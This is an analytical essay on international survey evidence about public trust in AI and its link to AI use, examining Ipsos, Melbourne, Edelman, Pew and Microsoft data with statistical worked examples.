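Differences in wording may also explain the contradictory results on benefits and harms. Ipsos asks about the "drawbacks" of products and services. Gillespie and colleagues ask how the benefits compare with the "risks" for respondents personally, and two-thirds of the respondents in their trend were asked about AI in healthcare or hiring. Someone who likes a translation app might tell Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm, but tell Gillespie and colleagues that software for choosing job applicants is too risky. Because concern about risks grew while expected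 benefits barely changed, a question that mentions risks would probably show a larger fall.

But differences in what surveys ask about can't explain the whole fall in the Melbourne results, because those results compare answers about the same things in both years. Leaving generative AI out of the comparison probably makes little difference either, since people trusted it about as much as AI in general.

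### Has the idea of AI changed?

Some of the fall in trust may come from a change in what people mean by "AI". Between late 2022 and late 2024, the share of employees who said their organization used AI rose from 34% to 71%, so many more people probably had a chatbot in mind in the second survey.

Greater understanding of AI doesn't seem to have caused the fall in trust. People rated their knowledge of AI at 2.6 out of 5 in both years, and the share who didn't know that social media uses it went from 44% to 46%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience of chatbots' mistakes has made people more careful about relying on AI. That is plausible, but the data show only that use rose while trust fell, not whether the people who started using AI were the ones who lost trust.

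The Melbourne team could test how much the changing meaning of "AI" matters by publishing the trend for each type of AI separately. People who read a description of software that helps doctors diagnose cancer have less need to supply their own idea of AI than people asked about AI in general. If the changing meaning explains the fall in trust, trust should have fallen much more for AI in general than for AI in healthcare. If it fell equally for both, people have probably become warier of AI itself.

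### Small changes in many countries

Ipsos compares excitement about AI in 2025 and 2026 for 28 countries. The changes range from a fall of 8 points in Germany and Britain to a rise of 7 in South Africa. The largest changes in a list this long are the most likely to have been exaggerated by chance.

At the 95% level, chance alone produces a "significant" change in one out of 20 countries where nothing has happened. Across 28 such countries, we should expect 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false alarms. The probability of at least one is:

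1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

One way to deal with this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% risk by the number of comparisons. Each country is then tested at 0.05 / 28, or about 0.18%, which raises the 1.96 in the margin formula to about 3.12.

| People in each wave | Margin for one country chosen in advance | Margin for the most extreme of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 7.0 points |
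| 500 | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |

Ipsos interviews about 1,000 people each in Germany and Britain, so the 8-point falls there pass the stricter test. In Britain, excitement fell from 37% to 29%. Because those shares are further from 50%, the stricter margin is only about 6.5 points, and the fall would exceed it even if rounding had added most of a point. South Africa's sample is about 500. Its 7-point rise would pass the ordinary test, but chance produces a change that large about once in 37 comparisons, so one among 28 countries is not surprising.

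These margins again treat the panels as random samples. Ipsos publishes a wider credibility interval of 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000. With that interval, the margin for a change is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, and the corrected margin is 7.9 points. The German and British falls are only slightly larger than the corrected margin.

The correction makes real changes easier to miss. South Africans, for example, may well have become more excited about AI. The correction is unnecessary for someone who had a reason to look at only one country before seeing the results, such as a researcher who predicted last year that British excitement would fall. That researcher can use the ordinary margin, but a journalist who searches the table for the biggest fall needs the correction.

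Multiple comparisons are much less of a problem in the Melbourne trends. Gillespie and colleagues list 13 indicators for 17 countries, or 221 comparisons. If nothing had changed, we would expect about 11 false positives at the 95% level but only about 0.2 at the stricter threshold they use.

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people in Ipsos surveys who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose in 18 of 26 countries. If each country's share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 18 would rise about 4% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the average rise of 3 points was real. But the calculation assumes that the countries are independent, and a change in how Ipsos recruited its panels could shift many of them at once.

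The comparison between 2025 and 2026 excludes India because Ipsos gives no earlier figures for it in the 2026 tables. Leaving them out seems wise after the switch from mostly face-to-face to online interviews, but it means nobody can check what happened after nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, which Stanford HAI calls the sharpest rise of any country. Excitement in India rose by only 2 points that year. If people had simply become more inclined to agree with statements, both figures should have risen by similar amounts.

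### The surveys from 2026

Several newer results suggest that attitudes in some rich countries have worsened again. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less positive after two years of improvement. Young adults changed most, becoming more skeptical about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. But across the 32 countries in Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited about AI and also the most likely to be nervous.

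Morning Consult's tracking also shows Americans becoming more negative about AI even as they find more uses for it. Trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025, the month of Edelman's poll (Laughlin, May 2026). If trust in AI itself followed a similar course, Edelman measured it near a high point, and a poll six months later might have found smaller gains.

Outside the English-speaking world, by contrast, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, rose over the year in nearly every country that Morning Consult tracks. In Japan, trust rose as each product's share of users increased by 15.5 points. Willingness to rely on AI had halved there by late 2024. Japanese opinion may have recovered since then, or people may have come to like the two products while remaining wary of the technology.

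### Which changes are well supported

The increase in worry after ChatGPT's release is the best supported of these changes. Ipsos, Pew and the Melbourne team all found it, using different questions and kinds of samples, and it was far too large to be chance. The fall in willingness to rely on AI between late 2022 and late 2024 is also well supported in most of the 17 countries, although the evidence comes from one research team and two survey waves.

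Edelman's increases in Brazil, Britain and China are probably partly real, because they are too large to be explained by sampling error and Ipsos and Gallup also found some improvement before 2026. Their size is doubtful because the figures being compared come from different surveys. Several pollsters' results support the recent cooling in the United States and Britain, but it covers only about a year and they measured different attitudes. There is no good evidence that trust is rising or falling worldwide.

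A forecaster also has to decide whether a change will continue. If nervousness had kept rising by 13 points a year after 2023, it would have reached 91% in 2026, but Ipsos found 50%. The Melbourne trend comes from only two surveys, so it can't show whether trust was still falling when the second one ended or had reached its lowest level a year earlier.

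## What trust in AI goes together with

Whether a rise or fall in trust lasts probably depends on its cause. If people distrust AI because they distrust the government that regulates it, a more accurate chatbot will do little to reassure them.

Pollsters and researchers mostly explain trust in AI by confidence in institutions, hope of economic gain, or familiarity. Few people can check an AI system themselves, so they depend on companies, experts and regulators to keep it safe. If confidence in these institutions matters most, trust in AI should be higher where people think well of them, and it should fall after a scandal even if the technology hasn't changed. If hope of economic gain matters most, trust should be highest among people who expect AI to make them or their country richer, and it should fade if AI puts many of them out of work. If familiarity matters most, trust should grow as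 more people use AI.

The surveys may also be measuring a general tendency to trust that has little to do with AI. Edelman asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, between 80% and 88% trusted each of the 11 groups listed, including friends, chief executives and online influencers. The 87% who trusted AI itself is about what we would expect from people who say they trust nearly everything. Americans were far more selective, with trust ranging from 24% for government leaders to 71% for friends and family.

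### The Melbourne model

Gillespie and colleagues used the answers of 46,524 people to compare several explanations for trust in AI at once. Their method, structural equation modeling, combines answers to related survey questions into one estimate for each concept, such as trust, and then measures how strongly these estimates are connected. Their measure of trust covers both willingness to rely on AI and belief that it is accurate and safe.

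The model has four pathways to trust, each with a direct path to acceptance as well. The path from trust to acceptance has a coefficient of 0.43.

| Pathway | What it includes | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current safeguards are adequate; confidence in organizations to use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
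| Motivation | Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, skill in using it, training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If two people differ by one standard deviation on the institutional measure but are alike on the other three, the model expects their trust to differ by 0.62 standard deviations. The last column adds the part that runs through trust:

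total link = direct link + (link to trust × 0.43)

For institutions, this is 0.17 + (0.62 × 0.43), or about 0.44. More than half of that runs through trust, compared with less than a third of the link for expected benefits. People may accept AI they expect to be useful even if they don't trust it much.

The model fits the answers reasonably well. Its comparative fit index is 0.94 out of 1, and two measures of its errors are 0.03 and 0.07, where 0 is perfect. It accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% in acceptance.

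Those percentages are very high for a survey of attitudes, probably because some of the questions overlap. The institutional pathway measures people's confidence that their government and big companies will develop and use AI in the public's best interests, not their trust in these organizations in general. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is unlikely to express much of that confidence, even if she thinks well of her government. The result therefore gives only limited support to the idea that trust in institutions carries over to AI.

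The model also does poorly at explaining why trust fell after 2022. In the 17 countries with two waves, the average rating of current AI laws was 4.0 out of 7 both times, although the share who considered them adequate fell in nine countries, most sharply in Germany. Knowledge and expected benefits also barely changed. Worry rose by 13 percentage points, but if its effect were the same as that of concern about risks in the model, this would lower the share of people willing to rely on AI by only about 1 point, and the actual fall was 9 points. Unless confidence in the organizations using AI collapsed, some factor that explains little of the difference between people must explain more of the change over time.

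### Edelman's regression

Edelman tried to predict who would be enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI. Its regression estimates how much each attitude adds to the likelihood of enthusiasm when the other attitudes stay the same. Ten attitudes had a statistically significant effect:

| Attitude | Increase in likelihood of enthusiasm |
|---|---|
| I am moderately or very informed about AI | 17.5% |
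| I trust AI | 16.3% |
| AI will improve my life in the next five years | 13.9% |
| AI is increasing the amount of certainty in my life | 9.5% |
| AI is increasing my optimism about the future | 7.0% |
| AI has improved my decisions about my health | 6.3% |
| AI improves my ability to solve personal problems | 5.2% |
| AI improves my understanding of complex ideas | 4.4% |
| Generative AI will help solve the problem of false information | 4.0% |
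| AI is a reliable source of trustworthy information | 3.9% |

Edelman doesn't explain whether 16.3% means percentage points or a relative increase. If 20% of people who don't trust AI are enthusiastic, the share among people who trust it would be about 36% if Edelman means percentage points, or about 23% if it means a relative increase.

Edelman also combined all five countries, and its description of the method doesn't list country among the predictors. Combining countries can create a link between trust and enthusiasm even if there is none within any country. Suppose 54% of people in China and 17% in the United States embraced AI, the rates Edelman found, whether or not they trusted it. If we combined 100 people from each country, 87 Chinese people and 32 Americans would trust AI, and 44% of that group would embrace it. The rest would be mostly American, and only 23% of them would embrace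 it. The 21-point gap would come entirely from the difference between the countries. In reality, trust does go with enthusiasm within countries, but the combined figure may well exaggerate the link.

### Why these models are weak evidence of cause

Edelman and the Melbourne report both call their predictors "drivers", but the Melbourne report's appendix states that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from the data. The same caution applies to Edelman's data.

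Because each model relies on a single questionnaire, a person's mood, or a habit of choosing high numbers, affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If that habit accounts for 20% of the variation in answers to each of two questions, the answers will have a correlation of 0.2 even if the underlying opinions are unrelated. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, 0 that they have no such link, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

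Some of the predictors are also nearly the same as the outcome. People who expect AI to improve their lives are naturally enthusiastic about it. The Melbourne model has a similar problem, because trusting AI and approving of its use are closely related opinions. Neither model uses recorded behavior as its outcome.

Gillespie and colleagues also assumed that trust leads to acceptance, but a model in which acceptance leads to trust could fit the same answers about as well. People who find AI acceptable, perhaps because everyone at work uses it, may come to trust it. A good fit shows that a model is consistent with the answers, but several different causes could have produced those answers.

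### Trust in government and hopes for the economy

Ipsos (2025) looked for explanations by comparing countries and found that differences in median age didn't explain much, so it added a question on whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of the 30 countries, and Ipsos suggested that this could explain some of their nervousness.

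| Country, 2025 | Trust government to regulate AI | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 80% |
| South Korea | 46% | 40% | 69% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 38% |

The other countries don't support this explanation. The Japanese trust their government on AI about as little as Americans do, yet they are less than half as likely to be nervous about it. Across all 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness is only 0.04. Leaving out Japan, the most unusual case, changes it to −0.15, which is still weak.

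Ipsos also noted that people in many of the countries most excited about AI trust their governments, and this link is much stronger, with a correlation of 0.71. Acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of their content) could inflate this link and hide a negative link between trust and nervousness, but excitement minus nervousness still has a correlation of 0.55 with trust in government. So people in countries with more trust in government on AI tend to be more positive about AI, though other differences between countries may explain why.

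Distrust of people might also make AI more attractive. In the same survey, an average of 54% trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted people not to. In Poland the figures were 58% and 33%. A Polish job applicant who expects a recruiter to be biased may prefer software, even if she has little confidence in whoever runs it.

Ipsos considered economic hope perhaps the most compelling explanation. The countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people expected it to help the economy. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that in 2026, Americans were the most likely of 32 publics to expect AI to make their economy worse. But these expectations are themselves opinions about AI, so they overlap with excitement about it, which is the same problem the regressions have. A better test would use people's views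 of the economy in general, or growth rates.

Edelman has similar evidence about individual workers. On average across five countries, 50% of employees who thought AI was making their jobs more secure embraced AI, compared with 21% of those who thought it was making their jobs less secure.

Ipsos went further in 2026, arguing that people who want to change their position welcome AI. This is plausible for an ambitious graduate in Jakarta. But across Edelman's five countries, an average of 54% of people on low incomes expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 31% on high incomes. This doesn't refute Ipsos, because having a low income isn't the same as wanting a better position, but it suggests that many people who could most use a change don't expect AI to bring it.

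### Countries and individuals

A pattern across countries can disappear or reverse among people within each country. In an invented example, people in country A trust their government far more than people in country B trust theirs.

| | Share who trust the government | Excited, among those who trust it | Excited, among everyone else | Excited, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
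| Country B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |

Country A has more trust in government than country B and more excitement about AI. Yet within each country, people who trust the government are 10 percentage points less likely to be excited about AI. Something else, such as faster economic growth in country A, must explain the difference between the countries. There is therefore no reason to expect that raising trust in government in country B would increase excitement about AI.

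In the Melbourne survey, people who placed themselves in their country's higher income groups were about twice as likely to trust AI as people who placed themselves in the lower ones. But people in advanced economies trusted it less than people in emerging economies. People who are well off by local standards may have better jobs and more training, which living in a rich country doesn't guarantee. Among respondents with high incomes, 70% had some AI training, compared with 18% of those with low incomes. Part of the gap in trust between income groups may also come from people who choose high numbers on every scale, since respondents rated their own income from 1 to 10.

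Familiarity with AI shows a similar pattern. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Pew Research Center. Hearing more about AI doesn't make people in rich countries keener on it. But in the same survey, better-educated people and those who were online almost constantly were more likely to be excited about AI, according to Futurism's news report *Désabusé et Méfiant*.

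### A test using general values

Most surveys about AI contain too few questions on other subjects to show whether trust in AI is part of a wider outlook. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of people's beliefs, has hundreds. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzes provisional data from it on 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is a judgment about society and doesn't measure willingness to rely on AI. Of the respondents, 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad. Most of the rest had never heard of AI.

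The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict these opinions from 287 other pieces of information about each person, excluding their country, and tested it on people it had not seen. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, and it was the only one that was consistently important across most of the countries. Without it, the model's score fell only to about 75%, presumably because other answers contained much of the same information.

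Support for the institutional explanation was mixed. When the model included people's other answers, having more confidence in government than others in the same country could predict an unfavorable view of AI. A separate analysis found that people who believed institutions were competent and honest tended to view AI more favorably, but only in some groups.

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by their values and circumstances, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in one group of secular individualists, but other religious groups were almost as favorable as the secular individualists. Differences between the 11 groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion, so people in the same group disagree about AI nearly as much as people in general do. Answers about AI partly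 reflect a general view of technology, but they don't simply follow from whether someone is religious, secular, liberal or traditional.

In the 24 countries, too, comparing national averages gives a different result from comparing people within a country. Of three groups of countries, the one made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the least optimistic about science but had the highest average share of people who thought AI was good, at 66%. The average was 61% in a more secular group that included Japan, Sweden and the United States. Yet within the secular countries, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots were about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI was good. Within the four more religious countries, there was no clear link.

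The 66% excludes people who had no opinion or hadn't heard of AI, which matters most in Indonesia and Egypt. The analysis was also exploratory, and many of the differences between the 11 groups of people changed when the researchers grouped people differently. Optimism about science remained important each time.

The model transferred badly to new countries, which may be the most useful result for forecasting. When the researchers trained it on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, its average score fell from 77% to 65%. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it did little or no better than guessing. A forecaster who learns what goes with favorable views in Canada and Japan can't assume the same things matter in Egypt.

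### Does use create trust?

People may use AI because they trust it, or trust it because it has worked for them. In Edelman's poll, 63% of frequent users of generative AI said it had improved their understanding of complex ideas, compared with 28% of rare users. Either explanation would produce this pattern, since people who get good results have more reason to keep using AI.

American opinion of AI has not improved as more people have used it, which suggests that use doesn't reliably create trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in a later survey. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans the same question a year apart. The share who were more excited than concerned was 10% in June 2025 and 9% in June 2026, when 52% were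 more concerned. Laughlin reports that the share who didn't trust AI at all rose by 9 points between August 2025 and May 2026, to 36%. New users may still have come to like AI while people who avoided it turned against it.

Employees' trust in AI also fell as its use spread at work. Across the Melbourne survey's 17 countries, their average trust in AI for their work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 out of 7 between 2022 and 2024. In Brazil, the share who trusted it fell from 77% to 56%. Errors may be part of the reason, but most people who reject AI don't report a very bad experience with it. Among generative AI users in Edelman's poll, 18% of those who rejected its growing use had had one, compared with 8% of those who embraced it.

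Experiments can show whether experience affects trust, because the researcher decides who gets which experience. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when algorithms outperform humans on average (cited in Flanders and Nungsari). Experience can therefore lower trust in a system that deserves it. Those experiments predate chatbots, which give users far more chances to see a system succeed.

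Researchers could run a similar experiment today by giving a random half of a large sample a paid chatbot and some training, then comparing the two halves' trust six months later. To test whether trust increases use, they could show a random half accurate evidence of a chatbot's reliability and record whether that half used it more than the other half.

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, is a cheaper alternative. With two rounds of interviews, researchers could estimate two equations:

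later trust = a × earlier trust + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier trust

If earlier use of AI strongly predicts later trust, but earlier trust barely predicts later use, then use tends to come before trust. In the reverse pattern, trust tends to come first. Both links could be strong, and something else, such as a new job, could still cause both trust and use to rise. But a forecaster who wants to predict adoption mainly needs to know how strongly earlier trust predicts later use, which repeated cross-sections like those by Edelman, Ipsos and the Melbourne team can't estimate.

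## Whether trust predicts the use of AI

Checking whether people use AI more in countries where they trust it more requires only a figure for trust and a figure for use in each country, not repeated interviews. But the main sources on use disagree badly. The use people report to pollsters is about twice Microsoft's estimate in the United States and about ten times its estimate in Nigeria, and the two methods rank countries very differently.

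### Reported and recorded use

The Melbourne survey counts people as users if they say they use AI at least every few months. The table compares its results, from the winter of 2024–25, with the AI user share that Misra and colleagues estimated for roughly the same period.

| Country | Say they use AI at least every few months | Microsoft's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 92% | 8.7% | 10.6 |
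| India | 92% | 14.2% | 6.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 91% | 59.4% | 1.5 |
| Romania | 62% | 15.3% | 4.1 |
| Denmark | 57% | 26.6% | 2.1 |
| United States | About 50% | 26.3% | 1.9 |

Of the six publics in the survey, Nigerians and Indians use AI the most and Americans the least. But by Microsoft's estimate, Nigeria ranks last in use and India second to last.

Internet access explains part of the difference, since only Microsoft's estimate includes people who are offline. The figures from Misra and colleagues imply that about 71% of Indians are online. If 92% of them used AI and nobody else did, 65% of Indians would be users, still more than four times Microsoft's estimate. The same calculation for Nigeria, where about 39% of people are online, gives 36%, also about four times Microsoft's estimate.

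The rest of the gap probably has several causes, including the unusual mix of people on survey panels. The Melbourne question also covers AI of every kind, so someone who only talks to a voice assistant could count as a user, while Microsoft looks for visits to 19 chatbots and similar tools. Microsoft may also miss much of the use on phones. The true share of Indians who use generative AI is probably above 14% and far below 92%, but that range is too wide to help much in judging how trust relates to use.

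### How Microsoft estimates use

Microsoft's more recent estimates, for early 2026, range from 70.1% in the Emirates to an average of 15.4% across the Global South. Behind each figure is a product of three numbers:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to computers × adjustment for phones

The share of Microsoft users who use AI comes from diagnostic data that owners of Windows computers and tablets let the company collect. The researchers exclude people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month. Our World in Data explains that this threshold covers everything people do on the device and that a single visit to an AI tool counts as use, so a student who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

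In some countries, particularly in Europe, most people refuse to share their data. For these countries, the researchers combine the country's figure with the global average, giving the global average more weight the fewer people share. Suppose 50% of the recorded users in a country visit an AI tool, the global average is 30%, and people there share data at half the usual rate. The adjusted figure is 40%, halfway between the two. This prevents extreme estimates based on little data, but it also makes countries with unusually high or low use look closer to average than they are.

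To allow for people without a computer, Misra and colleagues estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. They convert this into a score from 0.1 for the country with the fewest to 1 for the top tenth of countries. If the country in the example scores 0.5, its share of AI users on computers is 40% × 0.5 = 20%.

Phones come last, and Microsoft's records hardly cover them. The researchers assume that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as other web traffic. If phones carry 1.5 times as much traffic as computers, 20% on computers becomes 30% on phones. Some people use AI on both, so the researchers subtract an overlap, assuming that using AI on one device makes a person no more likely to use it on the other:

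20% + 30% − (20% × 30%) = 44%

That assumption is doubtful, since people who use a chatbot at work are more likely than average to have one on their phones. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true figure would be 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they may slightly overestimate use for this reason.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. In countries such as India, where most people go online by phone, it depends mainly on the traffic ratio, and nobody knows whether people there divide their AI use between phones and computers the way they divide their browsing. The estimate may also completely miss the use of chatbots inside messaging apps, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp.

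The estimate for China has a similar problem because Microsoft has little data there and its list of 19 tools includes DeepSeek but not Doubao, a popular chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft's own figures for China are also hard to reconcile. Misra and colleagues describe a rise from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the share at 16.3% in the second half of that year. Microsoft gives Nigeria a regional average, so it has the same share as Ghana, Mali and nine other countries.

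Richer countries have more computers, so Microsoft's estimate of the share of people who use AI would rise with income even if computer owners everywhere used AI at the same rate. This is partly realistic, because people need a device to use a chatbot. But it gives income an advantage over trust as a predictor of AI use, because the estimate already includes computer ownership. A fairer test would compare trust with the share of Microsoft users who use AI, before the adjustment for computers. Microsoft could publish that number for each country.

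### Enthusiasm and use across countries

The 2026 Ipsos survey covers 32 countries, which makes it convenient for a comparison with AI use, but it measures excitement about AI products, not willingness to rely on them. Microsoft's report for early 2026 lists only the 25 economies with the highest use. It therefore omits countries such as India, where people are very enthusiastic but estimated use is low, so the comparison needs the complete table for the second half of 2025.

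A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Ranks are better than the raw percentages here because a few extreme cases, such as Singapore, would otherwise have too much influence. Four of the 32 countries show how the calculation works:

| Country | Excited, 2026 | Rank | AI user share, late 2025 | Rank | Difference in ranks, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
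| India | 79% | 1 | 15.7% | 4 | 9 |
| Japan | 47% | 2 | 19.1% | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 33% | 3 | 28.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Britain | 29% | 4 | 38.9% | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With *n* countries, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

For these four countries, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) / (4 × 15) = −1, which means the two rankings are exactly reversed. Across all 32 countries, the correlation is about −0.7. People in countries that are more excited about AI generally use it less, by Microsoft's estimate.

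People in richer countries tend to be less excited about AI, but more of them use it. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and AI user share. A negative correlation between excitement and use across all countries would therefore not show that excitement discourages use. Among the 20 or so high-income countries in the Ipsos survey, the correlation is only about −0.2. With so few countries, the plausible range is about −0.6 to +0.3, so there could be a moderate negative link, a weak positive one or none.

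Another way to allow for income is a partial correlation, which estimates how excitement and use would be related among equally rich countries:

partial ρ = (ρ_EU − ρ_EI × ρ_UI) / √[(1 − ρ_EI²)(1 − ρ_UI²)]

Suppose that, across countries, excitement about AI has a correlation of −0.7 with use, and income has a correlation of 0.83 with use. The partial correlation between excitement and use, controlling for income, then depends on how closely excitement follows income. It is about −0.3 if excitement and income have a correlation of −0.7, and about +0.2 if their correlation is −0.9. Because such a modest change reverses the sign, surveys of 32 countries can't establish whether excitement slightly increases or decreases use. They do rule out the simple forecast that the most excited countries will have the most users.

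Internet access explains part of the link between income and AI use. When Misra and colleagues calculated AI users as a share of each country's online population instead of its whole working-age population, Germany's lead over India fell from 12.3 percentage points to 8.1, and India moved just ahead of Japan, at 20.1% to 19.1%. Among countries with their own estimates, the 15 with the least internet access averaged 9% use across the population, compared with 17% in the rest. Among people online, the averages were 23% and 20%. The researchers infer that people in poor countries want AI but lack access to it.

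This is the best evidence, though not very strong, that enthusiasm in poorer countries is more than a habit of giving positive answers. When few people are online, internet users tend to be educated and well off, and a graduate in Lusaka may have more in common with one in London than with most Zambians. The method can also produce odd results when it combines a regional estimate with a tiny online population. For example, it estimates that 55% of people online in Burundi use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. The 15 countries in the comparison have their own estimates, but the minimum score of 0.1 for computers may still raise the figures for the poorest of them.

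### Denmark and Romania

Comparing two European Union countries avoids some of these problems, because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, measures use with the same survey in each member state. In 2025, Denmark had the highest use of generative AI in the EU and Romania the lowest. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) asked whether trust is also higher in Denmark than in Romania.

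| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months (Eurostat, ages 16–74, 2025) | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| AI user share (Microsoft, ages 15–64, late 2025) | 28.7% | 16.2% |
| Use AI at least every few months (Melbourne) | 57% | 62% |
| Trust in AI, out of 7 (Melbourne) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Adequacy of AI laws and safeguards, out of 7 (Melbourne) | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Tend to trust the national parliament (Eurobarometer, 2026) | 67% | 25% |
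| Say they have the digital skills for daily life (Eurobarometer, 2024) | 89% | 56% |
| See robots and AI at work positively (Eurobarometer, 2024) | 86% | 55% |

Danes are 2.7 times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI, but they trust AI slightly less. They are also far more likely to trust their government, parliament and courts, so trust in AI does not follow trust in institutions. Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and chances to use AI at work or in education fit the difference in use better than trust does.

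Age differences support this view. Among Romanians aged 16 to 24, 44.1% had used generative AI, close to the figure for all Danes. Young Romanians were 2.5 times as likely to use it as Romanians in general, while young people across the EU were about twice as likely as the whole population. A national culture of distrust could explain Romania's low use only if it deterred older people much more than the young.

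The Melbourne survey puts Romania 5 points ahead of Denmark in AI use, reversing Eurostat's order. The surveys' wording can't fully explain the reversal. Melbourne covered AI in general and Eurostat only generative AI in both countries, yet the Melbourne figure is 1.2 times Eurostat's in Denmark and 3.5 times in Romania. The Melbourne sample is a likelier explanation, because 56% of its Romanian respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danes, although Lucau and colleagues describe Denmark as the country with more digital skills. They therefore treat Eurostat as the better guide to use.

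But the two countries' trust figures come from the same Melbourne panels. If those panels contain too many educated, urban Romanians who use AI, they probably also contain too many who trust it. Romanians who never go online could trust AI much less, and the national average might then fall below Denmark's. In the Eurobarometer, a regular EU survey that isn't limited to people in online panels, positive views of robots and AI at work were 31 points more common in Denmark than in Romania, a year before Eurostat measured use. That question was about approval rather than trust, and the mention of robots may have made Romanian factory workers think of layoffs. Still, the answers rank the two countries in the same order as their use of AI, so the similar trust levels in the Melbourne data may partly be an effect of who answered.

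Tracking changes within Denmark avoids the need to compare panels. Lucau and colleagues cite a Danish research centre's surveys in which private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, and use at work rose from 24% to 56%. Average trust in AI, as measured by the centre's index, stayed at 0.41. In a separate Danish survey, the share of people with a positive attitude to AI rose from 37% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, so people may have come to view AI more positively without trusting it more.

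The comparison covers only two countries, so it can't separate the effects of skills, jobs, income and age. But it shows that a country can use AI unusually heavily without having unusually high trust in it.

### Evidence that trust matters

Microsoft uses trust to explain why AI use is so much higher in the Emirates than in the United States. Its report on 2025 estimates use at 64.0% in the Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, and cites Edelman figures showing that about 67% of people in the Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

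Other countries fit the explanation poorly. According to the same report, trust in Western Europe was on average as low as in the United States, yet estimated use was 38.9% in Britain, 44.0% in France and 46.4% in Norway. In China, 72% trusted AI in the same Edelman survey, but Microsoft estimated use at only 16.3%. Data from China is thin, but the European cases alone show that countries with equally low trust can differ widely in use.

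In Microsoft's account of the Emirates, too, trust came at least partly after use. The government appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and put AI into public services years before ChatGPT. Microsoft argues that people came to trust the technology because it worked in their daily dealings with the state. If so, the 67% figure partly reflects the success of earlier adoption. A government that wanted to copy the Emirates would need to offer AI services that work, and a campaign to raise trust would do little by itself.

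Studies of individuals give more evidence that trust predicts use. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a survey of 934 people. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI 0.31 standard deviations more often, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, employment, years online and whether people lived in a city. If both measures follow a bell curve, a link of that size means that about 60 of every 100 people with above-median trust would also use AI more often than the median person, compared with 50 if there were no link.

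That difference is real, but trust accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how often people use AI and 3% of the variation in how many ways they use it. One of the three components of trust was associated with less use when the other two were held constant, so a total score can hide opposite relationships. Like Edelman's regression, the study relied on a single questionnaire, so it can't show whether trust came before use. Trust was more than twice as strongly associated with how well people thought they understood AI as with use, which fits the idea that experience builds confidence.

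People who rarely use AI also cite distrust as a reason. In Edelman's 2025 poll, 43% of infrequent users in the United States said they didn't trust the technology, compared with 5% in China. For a rough estimate of how much that could matter, suppose the same percentages applied to everyone Microsoft doesn't count as a user, and that everyone who cited distrust would start using AI if they trusted it. Gaining their trust would then raise the American user share from 31% to about 61%, and the Chinese share from 16% to about 20%.

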